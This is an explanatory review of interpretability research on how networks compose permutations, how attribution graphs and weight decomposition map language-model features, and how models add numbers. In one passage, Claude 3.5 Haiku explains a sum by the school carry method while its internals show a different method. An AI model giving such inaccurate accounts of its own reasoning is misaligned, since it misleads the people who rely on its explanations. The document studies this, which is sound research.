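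The team relied on guesses as well as inspection for the discovery. They used an analogy with a circuit for modular addition to guess how the output weights depend on the stored numbers, then checked the guess. One member, Jacob Drori, predicted that the vectors would form a ρ-set.

The ρ-set account explains how the neurons work together. For the standard representation, every combination of a starting place and a destination has its own neuron or neurons, and they all use the same five numbers a₁ to a₅. These could be the 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 from the earlier example. Take a candidate z and follow each object. Call the place where y moves it m. Then look at the place where z would put it, and call the place from which x moves an object there k. Apart from a constant, the circuit gives z this penalty:

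sum over the five objects of max(0, aₖ − aₘ)

If z is correct, k and m are the same for every object, so the penalty is zero. If z is wrong, k and m differ for some objects. The differences aₖ − aₘ always add up to zero, so if the five numbers are all different, at least one difference is positive and z gets a penalty.

For example, let x and y be the two swaps from before, and let the candidate be yx, the product in the wrong order.

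| Object starts in | y moves it to (m) | Candidate puts it in | x moves an object there from (k) | aₖ − aₘ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The candidate's penalty is 4, so it loses to the correct answer, whose penalty is 0.

Both earlier teams had described these neurons correctly. Wu and colleagues proved that any function with the two properties they had found, being constant on cosets and built from one irreducible representation, must come from a ρ-set. Either property alone is a weaker condition. The earlier teams had missed how the neurons relate to one another, for example that they share the vector a. This was hard to see when studying neurons mostly one at a time or in groups that use the same cosets, so in that sense the coset account had the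 wrong unit of analysis.

The new account also explains why the prediction about dimensions failed. The smallest ρ-set for the four-dimensional standard representation has 5 vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. The other four-dimensional representation needs at least 10 vectors and 100 neurons. How often networks learn each representation of S5 correlates with the size of its smallest ρ-set, rather than with its dimension, as Chughtai's team had predicted.

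### Interventions that any of the accounts could pass

Stander and colleagues had tested their account by changing the network. They expected exchanging the stored numbers for x and y to ruin its performance, because the two sets encode different cosets. Reversing the signs of both sets should do no harm, since the numbers would still cancel, but reversing only one should severely harm performance. Noise that raises the sums before the ReLU should do more damage than noise that lowers them, because many of those sums need to stay at zero. They also replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, which would let one neuron respond to both positive and negative sums.

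All these predictions came true, and the last change lowered the loss from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³. The team considered this a strange effect that the matrix account did not predict.

Wu and colleagues then made the same changes to networks trained to add modulo 53. The size of a subgroup must divide the size of the group, and 53 is prime, so the only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing only zero. The coset account therefore cannot apply to this group. Each figure is an average over 128 training runs.

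| Change | S5: accuracy | S5: loss | Modulo 53: accuracy | Modulo 53: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| Exchange the numbers for x and y | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Reverse the sign for x only | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Absolute value for ReLU | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
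| Noise that raises the sums | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Noise that lowers the sums | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

The modulo 53 networks had a higher loss before the changes because they trained for less time, but the changes had the same kinds of effect. The results on S5 are therefore weak evidence for cosets. The absolute value change is also weak evidence against the matrix account, because it had the same effect on modular addition, the task from which Chughtai's team generalised that account.

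The penalty formula shows why the absolute value helps. A ReLU can be split into two parts:

max(0, d) = d/2 + |d|/2

The d/2 parts add up to zero, so only the |d|/2 parts affect the answer. Replacing the ReLU with |d| therefore doubles the penalties, which makes an already accurate network more confident. Doubling the differences between logits roughly squares a small loss. The square of 0.0711 is 0.0051, close to the measured 0.0045. The square of 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ is about 4 × 10⁻¹², roughly ten times the measured value. By this estimate, doubling still reduces the loss by more than five orders of magnitude, whether or not the network uses cosets.

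A defender of cosets could cite the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, the later account in which networks that add modulo a prime use approximate groups instead of exact ones. McCracken and colleagues consider the coset circuits in permutation networks consistent with this account. If they are right, the two kinds of network might respond alike because they share a broader strategy. But the interventions would then support that strategy, not the specific circuit that Stander's team proposed.

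The interventions could still have refuted the coset account. If reversing both signs had ruined the S5 networks' performance, that would have cast doubt on the idea that the numbers work by cancelling. Wu and colleagues conclude that such tests can give strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it. Here, the researchers had not chosen the changes to distinguish between rival algorithms.

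### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

The team also ran a different kind of test using *compact proofs*, a method introduced by Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less computation than trying every input. If researchers understand how a network works, they should be able to skip most of the checking.

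Gross's team first tried this on small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running such a model on all 16.8 million inputs takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives its exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. A proof that used some knowledge of the model's parts took about 2²⁵ operations and guaranteed at least 95.31%. A shorter one took about 2²¹ and guaranteed at least 70.2%. Shorter proofs guarantee less because a proof must cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Small unexplained errors in different parts of a network may cancel in practice, but in the worst case they all add up.

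Wu and colleagues built their proofs for S5 as follows:

1. Construct an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer is ahead of the best wrong answer in that network.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's logits could reduce that lead.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the limit. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

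If the right answer leads by 5 in the idealised network and the real logits can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network is also right. A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the third step measures its distance from the real weights. Under the ρ-set account, the second step needs only a single run, because the idealised network's lead is the same for every pair of inputs.

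They trained 100 networks on S5. Trying every input took an average of 2.20 seconds per network, compared with 0.75 seconds for the ρ-set proof. The saving is small here but grows with the size of the group. The average guarantee was 50.4%, but about half the networks had guarantees close to 100%, and most of the others had 0%.

In some of the networks whose proofs failed, the vector a varied between neurons. In others, some of the required pairs of vectors were missing. Excluding both groups left 55% of the networks, with an average guarantee of 91.7%. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the team found these problems by investigating the failures. But both problems are visible in the weights, and the networks with a varying vector also tended to have higher losses and larger weights.

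All 100 networks had both properties that the earlier teams had found, so checking for those properties would not have shown that some of the networks work differently. The failed proofs exposed the assumption that one circuit would describe every network trained on this task. They did not show how the exceptions work, and the team still does not fully understand them.

Proofs based on the coset account could guarantee no more than 0% accuracy for any network. In the idealised coset networks, the right answer scored higher than the others, but the possible error was always larger than its lead. Because the coset account does not mention a bias, the team also trained networks without one, but still got no useful guarantee.

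Wu and colleagues warn that a useless guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation. Whoever translates an informal account into a proof may assume a worse case than necessary, and here Wu and colleagues did the translation while proposing a rival explanation. The 0% result means that they could not turn the coset account into a useful guarantee. The gaps they found in the account suggest why, but another team might write a better proof.

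Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, open with this dispute to show why the field needs standards for choosing between explanations. They consider compact proofs promising because a good proof must be both accurate and short. Jaburi also worked on the S5 proofs.

### Later work on the same task

Some of the structure found in the weights now has a theoretical basis. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training makes each neuron settle on a single irreducible representation, along with its complex conjugate if the representation uses complex numbers. The proof also yields the relationship between stored numbers and output weights that Wu's team had guessed by analogy. It covers only networks that square their sums instead of using a ReLU and that train on every pair of inputs, so it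 does not establish the ρ-set circuit.

Predicting which representations a network will learn has been harder. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still says researchers discover this only after training. Two months later, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, narrowed the choice for S5 to two candidates before training. Each candidate takes up 16 of the embedding's 120 dimensions. When they confined the embeddings to one candidate from the start, the median number of steps before the network generalised fell from 64,050 to 150.

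A basis built from cosets alone never led to generalisation in these experiments. A fuller coset construction, which included the representation the network needed, worked as quickly as the 16 dimensions did. In ordinary training, the networks relied for most of the delay on the even-or-odd representation, which cannot get more than one answer in 60 right. All 20 runs then settled on the same candidate, the one in the circuit that Stander's and Wu's teams had found. Jeong and colleagues don't know why every run ended with this candidate, but it needs fewer neurons, which may be part of the reason.

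Cosets have also turned up in networks that multiply long sequences of permutations. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, found that transformers trained on S5 got the first few products right, but after that could determine only whether the running product was even or odd. Recurrent networks passed through stages in which they could identify a coset but not the permutation within it. In recurrent networks trained on the 60 even permutations, Zhang and Li found a few activation directions that encoded the coset. When they swapped the activations along those directions between two runs and then gave both runs the same inputs, each run made the coset predictions that the other would have made without the swap.

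## What do maps of a language model's features reveal when no algorithm is proposed in advance?

The teams that studied permutations could examine every hidden neuron in their networks. A language model has far too many neurons for that, and most of them have several unrelated functions. Researchers have therefore built tools that split a model's activity into features and map how those features affect one another. They can draw this map without first proposing an algorithm, although they still make many choices in drawing it.

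### Why single neurons are hard to read

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, called *superposition*, for why a single neuron can represent several concepts. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

For example, a network can store three features in two numbers if the features rarely occur together. Suppose it gives them these directions:

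A = (1, 0)
B = (−0.5, 0.87)
C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only A is present, the network stores (1, 0). A later neuron can detect a feature by multiplying the stored numbers by that feature's direction and adding the results. This gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. After a ReLU, only A is left. When A and B are both present, the network stores (0.5, 0.87), and each reads as 0.5, half of what it would read alone. When all three are present, they cancel out and the information is lost.

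A researcher who looked only at the first number would see it rise for A and fall for B and C, and its outgoing weights would serve all three features. The weights are hard to read even when the features are known. In this example, A and B overlap by −0.5, which looks like a connection but has no effect if they never occur together. Ameisen and colleagues found such *interference* in a real model, where many of the strongest connections of a feature that promotes names of games led to features with no obvious link to games. More of the connections made sense when the researchers gave more importance to features that are active together, but this can hide cases where one feature keeps another off. Most of their maps therefore cover a single prompt and only the features active on it.

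### How researchers build an attribution graph

These maps are called *attribution graphs*. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The procedure has seven steps:

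1. Train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a large set of artificial neurons that imitates the model's blocks of hidden neurons. Each artificial neuron is a feature. It reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of the neuron block in that layer and in every later one. Training rewards a close match to the original blocks and penalises having many features active at once.
2. Put the features in place of the neuron blocks. This gives a *replacement model*.
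3. Adjust the replacement model to the chosen prompt. Copy the original model's attention patterns and the factors it uses to rescale its activations, and hold both fixed. Then add whatever the features failed to reproduce, in the form of *error nodes*.
4. Calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
5. Prune the graph by removing features and connections that have little influence on the output.
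6. Label the remaining features and group similar ones into *supernodes*.
7. Change the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on each token. Replacement models are rough copies of the original until researchers adjust them for a particular prompt. In an 18-layer test model, the best unadjusted replacement chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts, though the researchers had left out easy prompts, where the original was more than 80% confident. After the adjustments, the two models match exactly because the error nodes guarantee it, so the match is no evidence that they work in the same way.

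Holding the attention patterns fixed makes step 4 simple, because the contributions then just add up. The strength of a connection from a source feature s to a target feature t is

strength(s → t) = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight covers every direct route between the two features, including routes through attention heads, but not routes through other features. With invented numbers, a "Texas" feature with activation 2 and weight 0.6 would contribute 1.2 to a "say Austin" feature. Another 0.5 from a "capital" feature would bring the total to 1.7, which would activate "say Austin" if its threshold were lower.

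When deciding which features to prune, the researchers must also count each feature's indirect effects on the output. They rescale the connections into each feature so that their sizes add up to 1, multiply the connections along every route from a feature to the output, and add up the results. They can then remove features with low totals. With their usual settings, this removes about nine in ten of the features and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

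In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". A direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" operated at the same time. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features in the original model, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

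Lindsey and colleagues treat the graphs as a source of hypotheses that researchers must then test by intervening on the original model. They chose their feature labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. However, an intervention holds activations at set values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph, and tests of those effects cannot fail. The researchers therefore place the most trust in changes to the model's output.

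Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more broadly by removing features from the original model. The strength of one feature's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. When they made the same change in the original model and the adjusted replacement, the effects were similar one layer later but became less similar over the following layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of features than for long ones.

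It is also unclear how much the new features improve on the original neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found transcoders clearly better than a baseline that switched off weakly active neurons, but *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". Its transcoders copied the neuron blocks about as well as simplified versions built from the original neurons did. However, replacing the blocks with transcoders in the running model changed the model's predictions much more than replacing them with any of the neuron-based versions.

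### The planned rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They considered whether it had improvised, writing the line word by word and selecting a rhyme only at the end, or had selected the rhyme first and written towards it. They expected improvisation, since language models are trained to predict one token at a time. In that case, the graph would have shown features for the sound and the topic combining at the last word to promote "rabbit".

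When the researchers traced back from "rabbit", they found important features on the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line of the poem. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which later promoted the final word. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like", through features that prepare for a comparison. The model seemed to be choosing words that would lead to the rhyme.

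The researchers tested this in several ways:

- They suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, and the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The wording before the rhyme changed as well.
- They suppressed both planned words and added a "green" feature from another poem. This changed the final word only when they did it at the newline, and had no effect at the other tokens they tried.
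- They added "rabbit" or "green" to a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases.

One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the 70% success rate may include near misses. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan, or the transcoder lacked features for some of the planned words.

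The map showed that the researchers' expectation was wrong, but this was not strictly a framing error, because planning was already one of their two candidates. The map was useful here because it covered every token. A researcher who tested improvisation by changing activations at the last word could have found real effects there and never looked at the newline.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a closed model, so outsiders cannot reproduce it. They tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, using a much simpler intervention. They took the average activation at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added a multiple of the difference to the activation at a single token. In most models, the new rhyme then appeared about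 as often as the correct rhyme did without the intervention.

That result does not rule out improvisation. A model that chooses its rhyme only at the last word still has to look up the sound it is rhyming with, and changing the activations at the end of the first line may just change that sound. Another of their tests addresses this by removing the first line and the final word of the second, then having each model complete what was left. Every model produced the original rhyme sound more often than chance, so the earlier words of the second line had already been leading up to the rhyme.

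By contrast, Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that Qwen3 models do little planning when they complete couplets. Maar and colleagues also tested models from this family, but the two results may be compatible. Maar and colleagues mainly tested whether models prepare for a rhyme sound, while Hanna and Ameisen looked for the kind of planning seen in Haiku, which had features for particular words.

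How researchers search for a plan also limits what they can find. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places where a probe can read the coming rhyme from places where replacing the activations changes the rhyme. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeats the newline experiment on open models, but selects features by the words they promote instead of tracing back from a finished line. The paper acknowledges that this search can detect a plan only if the model stores it in features that promote the rhyming word.

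### Explaining where the model attends

The original graphs showed what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to one token rather than another. In some cases, that was the main thing to explain. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph indicated that the model answered "B" because it had attended to the letter B, but not how it had selected that letter. The researchers guessed that a "correct answer" feature on 1945 attracted the model's attention, but they could not test this with their graphs.

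Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to attention. An attention head scores a pair of tokens by multiplying a description of the token that is looking for information (the *query*) with a description of a token that might provide it (the *key*). If each description is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for each pair of features, just as

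(q1 + q2) × (k1 + k2) = q1k1 + q1k2 + q2k1 + q2k2

The researchers can then list the pairs that raise or lower the score most. They call this *QK attribution*, after the query and the key. To work out which head carried which information, they also replaced the transcoder with *sparse autoencoders*, which rewrite a layer's activations as a small number of active features. Unlike the transcoder, the autoencoders don't replace the neuron blocks with simple sums, so connections that pass through those blocks may hold only for the prompt being studied.

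The new graphs supported the guess about multiple-choice questions. A small group of heads attended to tokens with "correct answer" features, and did so more strongly when the context called for a choice between options. Weakening those features on option B and strengthening them on A or C changed the model's answer. The graphs only partly showed how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the information coming from other tokens.

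In another example, Haiku correctly answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that some heads became active when the object and the colour in the question fitted together, and others when they clashed. They called these *concordance heads* and *discordance heads*. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the input to these heads changed "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected Haiku to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it did.

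The same heads seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, again without any clear sign that the model had first calculated the sum. If this is right, a hypothesis-first search for "the banana's actual colour" would have targeted the wrong variable. The map suggested an explanation that the researchers had not been considering. They call their conclusion preliminary, partly because they do not yet know what other properties the heads can check.

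### Choices that shape the map

To build an attribution graph, a researcher first chooses a prompt and an output token. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and they call these a biased sample. Even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model is doing.

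A feature's label depends on how a person interprets example texts. For arithmetic features, the researchers could check their labels against every possible input, and they found numerous mistakes, such as mislabeling a feature for "6 + 9" as one for sums ending in 5. No such complete check exists for a feature that seems to concern refusals or fictional characters.

Researchers also have to use judgement when they group features. Ameisen and colleagues found no single feature that was active on all 12 prompts they had found that Haiku completes with "during". A "say 'during'" group therefore has to combine narrower features, and the researcher decides which differences to ignore. No automatic method they tried could produce all the groupings they needed, and they chose groups partly to suit the claim they wanted to make about the mechanism. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via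 Probe Prompting* (2025) automates the grouping and compares each intervention with one on the same number of random features, from the same layers but outside all the labelled groups. If the random features worked as well, the labels would not explain the intervention's effect.

The replacement model also leaves out part of the original model's computation. When the researchers disguised a request for password-stealing software with erratic spelling and capitals, error nodes took up almost all of the graph at those tokens, and they could not trace why the model refused. By default, graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity helps explain the output. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that are normally active, but familiar names switch them off. To explain a confident answer about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to suspect that these features matter and add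 them to the graph, or find them by comparing the prompt with one about an unknown name.

Cross-layer features can also hide steps. On a prompt about capital cities, a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced one another over several layers. The cross-layer version merged the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer, which made the graph easier to read but hid this reinforcement.

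Simpler tools can fail more completely. In a post on the forum LessWrong, David Udell describes an attempt to explain how GPT-2 small chooses the next word. The project found features with sparse autoencoders, estimated the connections between them from gradients, and graphed the results for five prompts. If the graphs explained the model's choices, the most influential feature just before the output should at least have matched the predicted word. It did so for only two prompts, the closing bracket after "Copyright (C" and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". For "Good morning starshine, the Earth says", the model's top prediction was "hello", but the feature promoted computer code.

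Even in the two successful cases, the features further back explained little. Some had no clear meaning, and the same "casual exclamations" feature appeared to contribute to both the bracket and "question". According to the write-up, explanatory circuits probably need features that span layers, like those in Anthropic's graphs.

Five prompts are too few to establish that, and the two projects also used different models and calculated connections differently. But other evidence supports it. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues measured the share of influence from input to output that passed through features rather than error nodes. It was 61% with a cross-layer transcoder and 37% with separate ones. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports about 80% on GPT-2 and a small Llama model with cross-layer transcoders, so GPT-2 itself does not seem to be the obstacle. A high share does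 not mean people can understand the features.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Transcoders imitate a model using different components, while *parameter decomposition* splits the model's own weights into simpler pieces. Parameter decomposition is therefore the closest large-scale successor to reading weights directly, which worked for modular addition. Earlier researchers had split weight matrices with standard tools such as singular value decomposition, which, as *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) explains, cannot separate mechanisms in superposition.

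Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how strongly the incoming activations point along one direction (v) and adds a proportional amount of another direction (u) to the output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that share neurons. During training, a second network estimates which pieces the model needs at each token. The aim is to keep the number of needed pieces small while ensuring that the rest are unnecessary.

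Pieces count as unnecessary only if any combination of them can be removed without changing the model's output. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an activation and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one does, so the method has to keep both. Without this rule, the method could build a lookup table, with a separate piece for each training text that reproduces the model's output on that text alone. The unrestricted alignment maps that let any hypothesis pass have the same problem. There are too many combinations to test them all, so training uses random ones and ones found by an *adversary*, which searches for the most damaging removals.

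They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. It used about 10,000 pieces, of which the model needed about 205 at each token. Doubling or quadrupling the number of available pieces did not make the method use more, whereas transcoders kept splitting their features more finely. With only the needed pieces switched on, the copy predicted text only about as well as the original model had after 8% to 12% of its training.

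One of the clearest findings is that a single mechanism can span several attention heads. Researchers often call a head a "previous token head" if it attends mostly to the token just before. Bushnaq and colleagues found one pair of pieces that produced this behaviour across several heads at once. Removing the pair's contribution eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had shown it. Someone who studied only one of these heads would have described it correctly but missed most of the mechanism.

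They also traced how the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost", which it does with a probability of 0.586. They made two maps, one that had to withstand the adversary and one that did not:

| | Six-piece map | 150-piece map |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "her" using only the mapped pieces | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Probability when an adversary partly restores other pieces | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

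The six-piece map looks simple. Some pieces carry the information that a princess is female to the next token, and others recognise "lost" as a verb that a pronoun might follow. These pieces are enough to produce "her", but they do not suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits look simple for the same reason. The count of 150 pieces is not definitive either, because it depends on how hard the adversary searches. When the adversary searched across the whole model, a measure of how far the predictions had moved was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. The researchers do not want complete resistance to the adversary, since it can exploit combinations that would never matter in practice, but they do not know how much resistance is enough.

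The researchers also edited the model by hand, changing the output of one piece so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised face. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects, and the researchers had picked a task that suited their approach. Still, they made their edit by working out what the piece did, without further training.

Larger models have been harder to map. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tie each piece of a weight matrix to a feature in the activations and train the pieces to reproduce that matrix's output instead of the whole model's. They tested one matrix in each of three models. They gave a language model five texts, four on which one piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20.

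| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces tied to features | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Bushnaq and colleagues' method | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Cao and colleagues ran the rival method themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues had found its pieces about as easy to interpret as transcoder features in their own small model. The new method also drops the rule that unneeded pieces must be removable in any combination, because that rule had mixed or harmful effects on the scores. The new method's pieces are easier to recognise, but its training gives less assurance that the model's computation is divided that way.

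Cao and colleagues then split all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small and examined the task with names, where the model has to choose "Mary" after "John gave a book to". They found pieces that detect a repeated name, and others that use this information to steer the model away from choosing that name. Deleting one pair from the weights greatly weakened a head's attention to the repeated name. The training used no information about the circuit, but earlier researchers had already identified the heads involved, so Cao and colleagues knew which heads to examine and how to label the pieces they found. Some pieces were still too coarse. One represented "the token after a name", but they had hoped for something as specific as "the token after John".

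## Do different methods find the same algorithm for addition in language models?

Several teams have used different methods to study how language models add two numbers, so addition is a good task for comparing what the methods find. People learn to add 36 and 59 in columns: 6 + 9 = 15, write 5 and carry 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. A researcher writing down a candidate algorithm would probably start with column addition and look for a variable that records the carry. *Parasite Features* described a search of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B, where the carry variable was probably an artefact of the alignment map.

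In most of the studies below, the model has to answer without writing out any working. Most of the models also have a single token for each number up to a few hundred, so the input doesn't separate the 3 from the 6 in "36".

### A rough sum and a last digit

Lindsey and colleagues built an attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To label the features, they plotted how active each one was on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A diagonal stripe means the feature depends on the sum, and a regular grid means it depends on the last digits.

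The graph contained two main paths. The first estimates the sum. Features for "add something near 57" lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to "the sum is near 92". The second finds the exact last digit. It runs from "ends in 9" to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and then to "the sum ends in 5". The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate is 3 too low, but numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart, so any estimate less than 5 off leads to the right answer. The model doesn't need to carry a one because the estimate already includes what the last digits add.

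The feature for 6 + 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. A simple neuron cannot skip this lookup and detect "the sum is 5" directly, because it adds a separate contribution from each number. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both activate the neuron, at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must activate it too, even though they equal 4 and 6.

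When the Anthropic team suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9 and the original tens digit. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, though the same reasoning would predict 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The 6 + 9 feature was also active in texts that contain no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volumes count up from 1959, the feature helped Haiku predict the year 1995. Replacing it with a 9 + 9 feature changed the prediction to 1998.

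The researchers did not need a candidate algorithm to find any of this, but they did borrow their plots from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), in which Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues used them to study single neurons. Plotting one number against the other makes ranges and last digits easy to see, but other patterns could be harder to recognise.

### How the model explains its answer

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, then asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for the one-word answer contained the same kinds of features as before, so Haiku had described a method it had not used.

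Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, which mostly describe what people do, but it learned to add because training adjusted its weights until it produced the right answers. Neither process requires the explanation to match the mechanism. Checking the explanation for mistakes would not have revealed the mismatch, since the school method also gives 95. A researcher who asked the model how it adds would have got the school method, which was already their hypothesis.

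### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent single numbers. They ran GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on the numbers from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform to the activations after the first layer. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out. For numbers up to 99, the activations also varied roughly along a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the line and the waves into a generalised *helix*, which describes each number a by nine values:

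a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

They included the period of 100 partly because its wave was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

To test the helix, the researchers gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activations with the helix values for the right one, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. At the best layer, the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the right number's real activations. The nine directions along which the activations varied most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not have this effect. On some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5 and dividing by 5, the nine directions did better than the helix, so the helix probably leaves out part of how the model represents numbers.

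On this account, the model adds by rotating around all four circles:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

Neighbouring answers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with period 100, so the circles with shorter periods help separate them, as extra frequencies do in modular addition. The numbers 95 and 195 fall at the same point on all four circles, so the model needs the straight line to tell them apart.

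In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the last token. The neuron blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock, after the algorithm from small networks that add modulo a prime, and say that this earlier work inspired their proposal. They could not find the step that combines the two helices, but they suspect that it uses the same trigonometric identities.

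That gap matters because a helix for the sum shows how the model stores its answer, and different methods of addition could store it the same way. Similarly, researchers found the product's matrix in the neurons of the permutation networks, but this did not show that the networks multiplied matrices. The helix for the sum also explained less of the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B than of GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, the other two models in the study.

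### Simple rules in separate neurons

Nikankin and colleagues had come to a different conclusion a few months earlier. They wanted to know whether models use a general algorithm for arithmetic or memorise the answers. They swapped activations between problems to find the parts of Llama 3 8B that mattered, and these parts alone reproduced 96% of its performance on the four basic operations. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough.

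Nikankin and colleagues then plotted the activity of these neurons. One was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the logits of those answers. Others responded when the first number was even or when a sum left a particular remainder when divided by a given number. On 226 − 68, each matching neuron adds a little to the logit of 158, and together they raise it above the logits of other answers. The researchers call this a *bag of heuristics*, which they place between an algorithm and memorisation.

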